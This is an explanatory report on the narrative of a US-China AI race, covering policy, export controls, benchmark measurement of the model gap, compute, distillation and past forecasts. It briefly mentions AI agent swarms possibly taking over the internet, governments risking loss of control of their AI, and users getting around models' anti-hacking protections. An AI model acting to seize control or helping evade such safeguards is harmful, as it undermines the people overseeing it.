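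Some people doubted the warnings from the start. The president of an American technology trade group told *Politico* that fears of a Chinese lead were "grounded in hysteria". *China Won't Win the Race for AI Dominance* (Frey 2020) began with the earlier fear of Japan. In 1988 a *New York Times* reporter wrote that American computer scientists had lost "any illusions" about their wide lead after assessing Japan's newest machines.

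The warnings became more official in 2021 with the final report of the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created and Schmidt chaired. The commissioners thought China could surpass the United States within a decade if current trends did not change. Because their forecast was conditional, it will be hard to prove wrong. They recommended that the Pentagon raise its AI spending fivefold and work more closely with commercial AI companies, and that the government tighten export controls on chip-making equipment.

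### The argument for lasting dominance

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, some officials in the Biden administration became more worried about AGI. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, set out the reasoning behind the idea that the first country to build it would dominate the rest:

1. AI systems take over most of the work of AI research, so progress speeds up.
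2. The leader has the best systems for this work, so its lead grows.
3. The leader uses AI to develop weapons and defences that nobody else can match, perhaps including a way to stop a nuclear rival from striking back.
4. It can then disarm its rivals at little cost and stay on top indefinitely.

The faster AI progresses, the larger the gap in capability that a given lead in time produces. If both countries' systems double in capability every *D* months and one country is *L* months behind, the leader's systems are 2^(L/D) times as capable. With a six-month lead, that is about 1.4 times if capability doubles once a year, but 64 times if it doubles every month. This calculation treats capability as a single number and assumes that the country behind cannot copy or steal the leader's work.

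Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in June 2024 that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that whoever was ahead might turn a temporary lead into a "durable advantage". In a 2025 paper with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, Schmidt suggested that a country that alone had superintelligence might be "as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs".

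*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes several objections to this argument. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that nuclear powers could find countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect spies to steal any breakthrough before it can give lasting power. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* calls the belief in Washington that the United States can "lock in" its lead hubris. Nobody has built AGI, so the argument cannot yet be tested. Its first step has become easier to believe now that AI companies use AI for much of their own programming, but the last two steps are still speculation.

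Aschenbrenner predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would become a formidable competitor once it recognized the importance of AGI, but even he did not say that China was already racing to build it. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Altman had reportedly described a Chinese project of this kind seven years earlier.

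### From DeepSeek to "China is going to win"

On 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model whose performance surprised many Americans. The next day Wang told Trump in a full-page *Washington Post* advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". On 26 January the investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and on 27 January Trump called it a "wake-up call". Andreessen's comparison went too far in one respect, because Sputnik was the first satellite and R1 followed an American model of the same kind, OpenAI's o1.

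The Trump administration asked for advice on a national AI plan that spring. In its March reply, OpenAI warned that China's Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". According to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright limits on training data. In July, the administration published its AI Action Plan, whose first line described "a race to achieve global dominance".

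On 5 November 2025 Jensen Huang told the *Financial Times* that "China is going to win the AI race", citing its cheaper energy and lighter regulation. Huang heads Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, and the US government was then refusing to let the company sell its best chips to China. Within hours of his remark, Nvidia published a softer statement in which he put China "nanoseconds behind America". The first remark was a projection and the second an estimate of the current gap, so they do not contradict each other, but neither came with evidence about how good the two countries' models were.

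### Opposite policies, the same rival

Once they had agreed that the United States had to beat China, people used that goal to justify very different policies.

| Policy | Some of its supporters | Their argument about China |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer chip exports | Biden officials, Anthropic | China cannot build the best AI without the best chips |
| More chip exports | Nvidia, Trump's adviser David Sacks | If China buys American chips, it has less reason to develop its own |
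| More military spending on AI | The 2021 commission, Palantir, Scale AI | The country that uses AI best in war will win |
| Fewer rules for AI companies | Andreessen's firm, Meta, Trump officials | Rules slow American companies and let China get ahead |
| A government AGI project | The 2024 commission | The United States has to build AGI first |

The Pentagon's annual request for AI money rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Wang, whose company won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022, later told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The data company Palantir, whose chief executive argued that either America or its adversaries would "own AI", won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Companies that warned about China thus also sold a lot to the Pentagon, but it doesn't follow that the warnings won them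 the contracts, since the armed forces had other reasons to buy software.

Export controls were more clearly connected to the fear of China. In October 2022 the Biden administration stopped American companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. The rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version for China with slower data exchange. In October 2023 the government dropped the data-exchange limit, which extended the ban to the H800. DeepSeek used H800s for R1 and the model before it, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026).

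Phenomenal World (2025) argues that these chip restrictions were at least as likely to have encouraged Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Nobody can know what Chinese companies would have built with unlimited chips. The restrictions make the warnings harder to judge afterwards, because they can directly slow China down. If China fails to overtake the United States, supporters of the restrictions will be able to argue that the warnings were right and the policy worked.

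Under Trump, the government moved from withholding American technology towards selling it. Sacks defined winning the race as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Officials still talked about a race, but they had rejected the main reason others gave for it, which was that one country might soon reach AGI first. Without that prospect, there is much less reason to keep chips from a rival. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful chip though not its best, to approved Chinese customers.

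### Opposition to AI rules

In 2024 California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to safety-test their most powerful AI models before release. Marc Andreessen's investment firm paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Andreessen had already written that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. His main public reason was that it covered only the largest models and could give people a false sense of security, so the argument about China may not have been decisive.

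Warnings about China did not always succeed in Congress. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) notes that supporters said the country would otherwise lose an AI arms race to China. The Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1.

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University and is affiliated with Yale, argues that the case for deregulation depends on three mistaken assumptions: that a short burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that regulation slows companies substantially, and that the lead is worth more to national security than the safety given up for it. The first is the weakest, because competitors copy new AI methods quickly. As for the second, how much regulation slows companies depends on the rule, since a requirement to report accidents burdens a company much less than a ban on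 training larger models.

The White House reportedly postponed an executive order on AI safety in May 2026. In June Trump signed an order that let companies decide whether the government would review their new models. But that same month the administration used export control law to ban two advanced Anthropic models for a couple of weeks, because it feared that users could get around the models' protections against hacking.

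### The slowdown dispute of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to slow down together. In an essay he warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He argued that no company could solve the problem alone, so he wanted common safety standards among democracies and negotiations with authoritarian powers such as China. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call, as did Altman, whose company had warned 18 months earlier that China was determined to overtake America.

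Trump refused, telling reporters "We're leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he dismissed the companies' fears as "a hoax" and repeated this in a phone call to Huang at a conference. Sacks suspected a commercial motive. He accused Amodei of seeking rules that would hold back newer competitors, and said AI companies faced huge legal claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

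*Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Chinese state media called the proposed slowdown an American strategy to contain China, and that European governments said halting AI was not an option. *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026), a commentary, agreed with Trump that a slowdown would help China.

Trump was right that a slowdown by American companies alone would give Chinese companies time to catch up. But Amodei had proposed a joint slowdown that included negotiations with China, so calling it a gift to China does not answer his proposal. A better objection is that China might refuse to join, or agree and then cheat. The reaction of Chinese state media gives some support to the worry that China would refuse, although *Transformer* noted earlier in the year that the two governments were considering official talks on AI.

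### What the study of the race story found

The fullest account of who promoted these claims is *When the Chips Are Down*, a paper from April 2026 by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. One of the four also wrote the article in *Transformer*, which Hashim edits and which draws heavily on the paper. They trace how technology companies used the idea of a race with China to win military partnerships, influence export controls and weaken regulation. Their evidence is of four main kinds:

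- dated statements by executives, such as Zuckerberg's testimony and OpenAI's advice on the Action Plan
- what the speakers gained, including defence contracts and investment returns
- links between companies and the officials who made AI policy
- Chinese policy documents, which they compare with American descriptions of China's aims

Aschenbrenner is among those who stand to earn investment returns. Soon after writing that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and calling for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing power and energy, he started a fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. By the time of the article, it managed more than $1.5 billion. Both administrations also had links to AI companies or their investors. Michael Kratsios, one of Trump's senior technology officials, had been a managing director at Scale AI, and Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen's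 firm.

This evidence shows that the race story was useful to many of the people who told it. It is weaker evidence of whether they believed it, and the paper allows for sincere believers as well as people looking for contracts. Technology companies also took opposite sides on chip exports and, in September 2026, on a slowdown, so the industry does not have a single interest. Examples chosen because companies used the argument cannot show how often policy would have been different without it. *Transformer* also has an interest, which it discloses. Its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also paid for some of the research groups that influenced the export controls and once gave OpenAI $30 million.

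In a separate chapter, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh makes the stronger claim that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". This challenges the second and third claims but has little bearing on whether Chinese companies are catching up, since a company can overstate China's ambitions and still be right about the country's progress. Critics had also said the story exaggerated China's abilities, according to He and Heeks's review of earlier writing on an "AI cold war".

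### What Beijing says and does about AGI

China's most detailed national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative of 2025, aims to put AI to use throughout industry and public services, partly to help the economy cope with an ageing population. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan published in March 2026 mentions AGI only in a promise to "explore development paths" for it. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which spread through whole economies and gave no single country permanent control.

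Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, likewise told a House committee on 16 April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology and are not aiming for AGI (Chan 2026, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) adds that the United States leads in building larger and more sophisticated software agents, while China leads in physical AI, such as robots.

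Chinese leaders have occasionally used the term AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, told officials to pay attention to the development of AGI and guard against its risks. But the Chinese phrase translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and does not necessarily mean a machine that could replace most skilled workers.

Chinese companies have been less cautious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. *Transformer* argues that they spend only a fraction of what Western companies do, and compares the roughly $2 billion Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion Microsoft put into OpenAI. Zhipu is a poor example because it is fairly small. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years. Some leading Chinese scientists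 doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs an AGI institute in Beijing, thinks an AI would need to interact with the physical world.

The Chinese government has not gathered the country's AI chips into one national project, a step that *Transformer* considers necessary for a serious state effort. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has the secrecy that surrounded early nuclear weapons. These facts are good evidence against a Chinese Manhattan Project, but weaker evidence against a race. The US government has not taken control of its companies' chips either, yet several of those companies are openly trying to build superintelligence. China could pursue the same goal through Alibaba or DeepSeek without announcing a government programme.

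### Why some people still think the danger is real

A warning can be correct even when the person giving it profits, and some of the people most worried about China had no chips or software to sell. Jason Matheny, one of the officials whom *Wired* credited with laying the groundwork for the 2022 export controls, had studied threats to human survival at Oxford. AEI's *AI competition with China continues to heat up* reports that Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the committee that heard Chan, told the same hearing that the United States had to keep "a decisive lead". He argued that China's smuggling of American chips showed how badly it wanted advanced AI. The smuggling is good evidence that Chinese companies need better chips, but they would need them for ordinary products as well as for AGI.

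Others worry about the same strategy that reassures critics of the AGI race. *America Can Still Lose the AI Race*, by the Oxford lecturer McBride and a co-author, warns that China could pull ahead by using its own AI throughout its economy. If Beijing is concentrating on use, as Chan says, the lack of a Chinese AGI project would not reassure McBride. The danger depends on whether China has become better at spreading new technology since 2020, when it was well behind the United States by Ding's figures.

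The claim about lasting dominance also has defenders outside the companies. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race story a fiction but thinks it plausible that AI could one day let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. Rendall and colleagues also take that possibility seriously, but they draw the opposite conclusion from Aschenbrenner, who wanted the United States to build a lead large enough to let it slow down for safety. They argue that a rival might strike before the lead became decisive, and that a government in a race would be tempted to accept a serious risk of losing control of its own AI. They also think that China is not visibly racing yet, and that American officials who insist it is could give Beijing a reason to start.

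## How far China is behind in AI, and how the gap is measured

In December 2026 American companies still had the best publicly available AI models. Recent estimates put the best Chinese models between a few weeks and eight months behind, and one widely reported figure put the gap at about 3 percent. The American lead in computing power was far larger. These figures measure different things, and some come from organisations with a stake in the answer.

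### The lag in months

One way to measure the gap is to take a new Chinese model, find the first American model that was equally good, and count the months between the two releases. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, does this with an index that combines many tests. Every leading model on the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

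The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) treats models like students taking the same exam. If a model has ability θ and a question has difficulty δ, the chance that the model answers correctly is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A model has a 50 percent chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, which puts every model on one scale even when some tests are much harder than others.

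In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the best Chinese model it had seen, on nine tests in five fields. It found V4 about eight months behind the leading American models and roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5 (CAISI, 2026). On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 appeared only two months behind.

CAISI had chosen its tests in advance, and two of them were not public, so DeepSeek could not easily have trained on the questions. On one of these, PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 scored 44 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software bugs, the scores were much closer, at 74 and 81 percent. V4 may have done better on the public test because it had seen the questions, or PortBench may simply be harder. The second explanation is plausible because GPT-5.4 mini, a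 small American model, had almost the same scores as V4, with 73 percent on SWE-Bench Verified and 41 percent on PortBench. CAISI is supposed to promote American leadership in AI, which is a reason to check its work, but it published its method and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results.

Two months later the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, released GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, in overall ability. In hacking and other cyber tasks, it matched an American model four months older than itself.

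The shortest estimates followed the release of Kimi K3 by Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, on 16 July 2026. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, ranked K3 third, behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. China appeared to be "rapidly erasing America's lead", according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Chow's *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (2026), in the *South China Morning Post*, reported that the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. Alibaba, which owns the newspaper, had just released a strong model of its own. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, thought K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a lag of six to eight months, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.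 But he also told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

By mid-September K3 had fallen to ninth place, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). The lag is shortest on the day a strong Chinese model comes out and grows until the next one, so estimates made in launch week understate the usual lag. Moonshot's own results were also weaker than the headlines suggested. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 tests Moonshot published and Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

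In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of American export controls, China's still-developing chips and a crackdown on copying from American models.

### How a 3 percent gap can mean four months

In October 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of about 3 percent, the smallest on record. The Chinese state owns the newspaper, but the figure came from Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of an American company. Bloomberg's analysts had put the gap at 15 percent earlier in the year and 9 percent in May. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported their June figure of 6 percent. The fall to 3 percent followed DeepSeek's release of V4.1 Flash in September. China Daily does not explain how the analysts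 calculated the gap.

A model that scores only a few percent below the leader can still be months behind. The best models score around 150 on Epoch AI's index, and Epoch estimates that the top score has been rising by about 14 points a year. At that pace, a model 3 percent below the leader would be 4.5 points, or about four months, behind. Bloomberg's analysts used a different scale, so their figure can't be converted into months this way, but a gap of a few percent and a lag of months can be compatible estimates.

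The best-known percentage comes from Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly report, whose 2026 edition described the gap as "effectively closed". In March 2026 the top American model led the top Chinese one by 2.7 percent. The Stanford researchers compared scores on Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The leading scores there are around 1,500, so 2.7 percent is about 40 points. Under Arena's scoring formula, a model with a lead of *d* points should win a fraction of its contests equal to

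1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A model with a 40-point lead is expected to win about 56 percent of head-to-head votes. Expressing the gap as a percentage of the scores means very little, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, the percentage gap would shrink to 1.6 percent without any change in the models. Users also vote based on what they can recognise as better in a short exchange, and a difficult software project is hard to judge that way.

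Percentages on ordinary tests depend heavily on how hard the questions are. In CAISI's results from the spring, GPT-5.5 was 460 points above DeepSeek V4 on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5's odds on any given task were therefore about 14 times as good. The formula gives these success rates:

| GPT-5.5 succeeds | DeepSeek V4 succeeds | Difference in percentage points |
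|---|---|---|
| 99.9% of the time | 98.6% | 1 |
| 99% | 88% | 11 |
| 90% | 39% | 51 |
| 50% | 7% | 43 |

Two models of different ability will look practically equal if they are tested only on very easy questions. The same effect appears in CAISI's scores. GPT-5.5 averaged 98 percent and V4 averaged 96 percent on its three mathematics tests, but they were 34 points apart on PortBench.

A single index can suggest two different lags. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have scored 8 points below the best closed models, according to Epoch AI. At 14 points a year, the open models would need about seven months to gain those 8 points. But Epoch puts the lag at four months, because it counts back to when a closed model first reached the same score, and the top score rises unevenly. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just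 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, also found a four-month lag for Chinese open-weight models.

### Models the public cannot use

All these comparisons depend on which American models they include. In 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. CAISI tested it and published the results alongside those for GLM-5.2. On ExploitBench, where a model tries to turn known software flaws into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57 percent, GPT-5.5 scored 41 and GLM-5.2 scored 21. Anyone comparing only public models would have missed nearly half of the American lead on that test. On PortBench, including Mythos Preview made little difference, since it scored 80 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

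Unreleased models also affect the lag in months. If American companies used their best models privately for three months before releasing them, while Chinese companies released theirs at once, a six-month lag between public releases would mean a true lag of nine months. Chinese companies may also hold back models, which nobody outside the companies has measured.

### What DeepSeek R1 achieved and what it cost

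DeepSeek's R1, the model that caused alarm in January 2025, is a *reasoning model*, which works through a problem at length before it answers. The first well-known reasoning model was OpenAI's o1, released as a preview in September 2024 and in full that December. DeepSeek reported that R1 solved 79.8 percent of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 79.2 percent for o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5 percent and o1 scored 75.7 percent. So DeepSeek had nearly matched o1 about four months after the preview and less than two months after the full release.

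DeepSeek also explained how it had done so. It gave the model many problems whose answers a computer could check and rewarded it for getting them right. Over time the model learned to write longer chains of reasoning and correct its own mistakes.

People often quote $5.6 million as the cost of R1, but DeepSeek gave that figure for the final training run of V3, the earlier model from which it made R1. The run took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which DeepSeek priced at an assumed rental rate of $2 an hour. V3 was cheap to train partly because it used only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters to process each piece of text. DeepSeek later put the additional training that turned V3 into R1 at $294,000. The $5.6 million is plausible for one training run, but it leaves out earlier experiments, salaries and the cost of buying the chips, so it is not the full cost of catching up with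 OpenAI.

Cheap training also did not guarantee that DeepSeek's models would be cheap to use. In the autumn of 2025 CAISI compared three of them with four American models on 19 tests. The American models won nearly all the tests, and DeepSeek's models cost more to run, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. By the following spring, however, DeepSeek V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven tests where CAISI compared their costs.

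### Distillation and efficiency

Another explanation, offered by American officials, is that Chinese companies caught up through *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer sends the stronger model a huge number of questions and trains a new model to give similar answers. This costs much less than starting from nothing, because the stronger model already gives good answers that the new model can imitate.

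On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of doing this on a large scale since 2024. The agencies said the companies had bought American subscriptions in bulk and extracted "capabilities worth billions" (Osmonbekov 2026, *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens*). They also said the practice had let DeepSeek understate its training cost. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless".

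Distillation probably explains part of how China has narrowed the gap, but nobody knows how much. In November one US official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Measuring its contribution would require training the same model twice, with and without answers from American models, which would be very expensive.

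Distillation cannot fully explain R1. OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, so DeepSeek could have copied o1's answers but not the full reasoning behind them. The method DeepSeek published does not require reasoning from another company's model.

Kimi K3 may offer evidence of copying. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026), a joint British and American government study, found that the model performed "significantly below" the newest leading models on cyber tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, may explain this. The idea is reasonable, since a distilled model will be weakest where those answers are scarce, and American companies try to stop their models from helping with cyberattacks. But a model that was a few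 months behind in everything would also show its largest gaps on the hardest tests.

Chinese engineers also found ways to do more with fewer chips. Language models use a mechanism called *attention* to relate each piece of a text to the others. In the standard version, 100,000 pieces of text require up to 10 billion comparisons. If the model compares each piece with only the 2,000 most relevant ones, the number falls to 200 million, although selecting them also takes some computation. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, told Osmonbekov that Chinese labs had cut such calculations by "an order of magnitude" because they lacked the computing power to do without shortcuts.

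### Computing power

The United States has about 74 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to a White House report that Osmonbekov cites. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, puts the American share at 70 percent and the Chinese share at 10 percent.

One of China's largest AI data centres is Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Researchers estimate its capacity from satellite images, cooling equipment and company statements. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, estimates that it equals 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit for computing power. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's data centres together have about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, 21 times as much as Horinger.

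This gap can also be measured in time. According to Epoch AI, the world's largest single site had 80,000 H100 equivalents in August 2024, and the record has doubled every seven months since. Horinger is therefore about as large as the largest site was 27 months earlier. Its owners could reach 141,000 H100 equivalents by early 2028, which would still be below the record in February 2025.

Huawei's main problem is a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei. The ratio should fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese factories expand, but by then Nvidia will get nine times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte. At those ratios, Nvidia would still produce roughly 100 times as much computing power as Huawei.

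Chinese companies can also buy American chips, legally or not. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029. The article defends export controls, but its estimate of Huawei's weakness is close to Epoch's.

DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips were already handling a substantial share of the live traffic for V4.1 Flash. This shows that Huawei's chips can serve a popular model to real users. It is weaker evidence that they can train the next model, since training requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks.

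Chinese models are only months behind despite this large gap in chips. Epoch thinks that most of the world's AI computing power does not go to building the leading models, so national totals exaggerate the advantage of any one American company. Repeating an advance also takes less computing than discovering it, because the first company had to run all the experiments that failed. Chinese companies have less computing power for experiments, which may help keep them behind.

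### Who uses Chinese models

Chinese models are doing best among software developers, many of whom choose them because they are cheap. On OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models, V4.1 Flash was the most used model in the 30 days to early October 2026, processing about 85 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash came third, with 55 trillion. These figures leave out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, and developers give cheap models large routine jobs, which inflates their token counts.

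Some American companies use Chinese AI models. The Republican chairs of two House committees reported in November 2026 that Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor had adopted them, and called the trend a security risk. Larridin, a company that tracks how businesses use AI, told Osmonbekov that Chinese models did about 75 percent of its customers' engineering tasks "reasonably well" for a fifth of the price of American ones. American models were still better at the most complex work.

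None of this shows that AI has spread widely through China's own economy. Besides the rankings that showed China much weaker at spreading technology than at inventing it, Ding gave the Senate two other comparisons in 2023. China ranked 83rd, 67 places below the United States, in a United Nations agency's 2017 index of access to and use of information technology. In 2018 more than 85 percent of American firms used cloud computing, over twice the Chinese rate. Cloud services matter because most companies reach AI models through them. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding later cited reports that China had less than half as many people with AI skills as the United States.

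All these figures are old. Under its AI+ plan, the Chinese government has since set targets of 70 percent "deep integration" of AI in six key areas of the economy and society by 2027, and 90 percent by 2030. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* argues that Americans underrate this effort because they judge the race by their own measures, such as test scores and the size of data centres. That is a fair criticism, but the targets don't show what Chinese companies have done. It is also unclear what would count as deep integration, so officials could report success without much change in how people work.

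An American company that adopts a cheap Chinese model adds to China's influence, but it also spreads AI through the American economy. By Ding's reasoning, the United States gains from this spread, as it did in the late nineteenth century when it put European inventions to use faster than Europe did.

### How past forecasts have done

The people who warned of a Chinese lead and the people who dismissed the idea have both made claims that can now be checked.

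| Claim | Year | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Schmidt: China will catch up by 2020 | 2017 | Wrong |
| Schmidt: China will be better by 2025 | 2017 | Wrong |
| Graham Allison: China is already a "full-spectrum peer competitor" | 2019 | Wrong for language models |
| Allison and Schmidt: China might lead in applying AI within a decade | 2020 | Undecided until 2030 |
| Carl Frey and Michael Osborne: China is less likely to overtake America in AI than Japan was in computers | 2020 | China has not overtaken so far |
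| The commission Schmidt chaired: China could take the lead within a decade | 2021 | Undecided until 2031 |
| Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding: Chinese language models trail by "years, not months" | 2023 | Slightly too high when written, wrong by 2025 |
| Ding: the American lead "should endure" | 2023 | Right so far, but the lead is much smaller |
| Jensen Huang: China is "nanoseconds behind" | 2025 | Wrong, since the lag was months |

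Schmidt's first forecast was clearly wrong. In 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, the language model on which it later built ChatGPT. In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, an interview from June 2023, Ding said that Chinese companies took another one and a half to two years to produce models as good. Ding also complained that Americans overreacted to each new Chinese model, such as Wu Dao 2.0, a very large model that attracted great attention in 2021 but that hardly anyone mentioned two years later.

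That interview is also the best evidence on the claim that China was "years, not months" behind, which Ding and his co-authors published the same month. A lag of 18 to 24 months can just about count as years, but on Epoch's index the gap has never exceeded 14 months since 2023. The claim described the gap at the time, so DeepSeek's R1 could not make it false, but R1 did show how quickly it had gone out of date. Nineteen months after the article appeared, DeepSeek was about four months behind in the newest kind of model. Later models from Z.ai and Moonshot showed that DeepSeek was not an exception.

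The authors had given reasons to expect the lag to last: Chinese companies relied on Western researchers to open up new approaches, had to obey censors, lacked good Chinese-language text and could not get enough advanced chips. The chip shortage was real and continues, but censorship did not stop Chinese companies from building strong models. Ding also said in the interview that open-source methods of spreading AI were not available to Chinese companies at the time, but by 2026 these companies were making the best open-weight models in the world.

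Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told China Daily that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough, but that the gap had since shrunk to two or three months. Almost all independent estimates of the gap are longer than that. Other Chinese experts quoted in the article were more cautious. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, said China still had to catch up in advanced chips and in the basic design of AI systems, and needed more breakthroughs of its own.

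## Cases in which American officials underrated a rival

To show how often Americans exaggerate, a list of false alarms must also include the dangers they missed. Some of the misses were large. American officials did not expect the Soviet Union to have an atomic bomb as early as 1949 or to build as large a missile force as it did in the 1960s. Many officials also dismissed Japanese fighter aircraft before Pearl Harbor and Chinese manufacturers in the 2010s.

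### The Soviet atomic bomb of 1949

In July 1948 the CIA told President Truman that the Soviet Union would most probably complete its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, and that mid-1950 was the earliest date even "remotely possible" (*Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, 1948). The Soviets tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. An American weather plane picked up radioactive debris five days later, but on 20 September CIA analysts still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date, according to Burr (2009), who edited a collection of documents on the test. Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September.

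Some predictions had been much less accurate. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the American bomb project, expected the Soviets to need 20 years to build a bomb, and Truman thought they would never build one, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. Groves doubted that the country's industry could give Soviet scientists the support they needed.

The CIA historian Steury (2005) explains in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that Soviet secrecy left the agency's analysts with very little direct evidence, so they reasoned from the supply of uranium. The United States and Britain controlled nearly all the known high-grade ore, which was at least 50 percent uranium, while some Soviet ore contained only 1 or 2 percent. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviets had too little uranium to build a bomb quickly.

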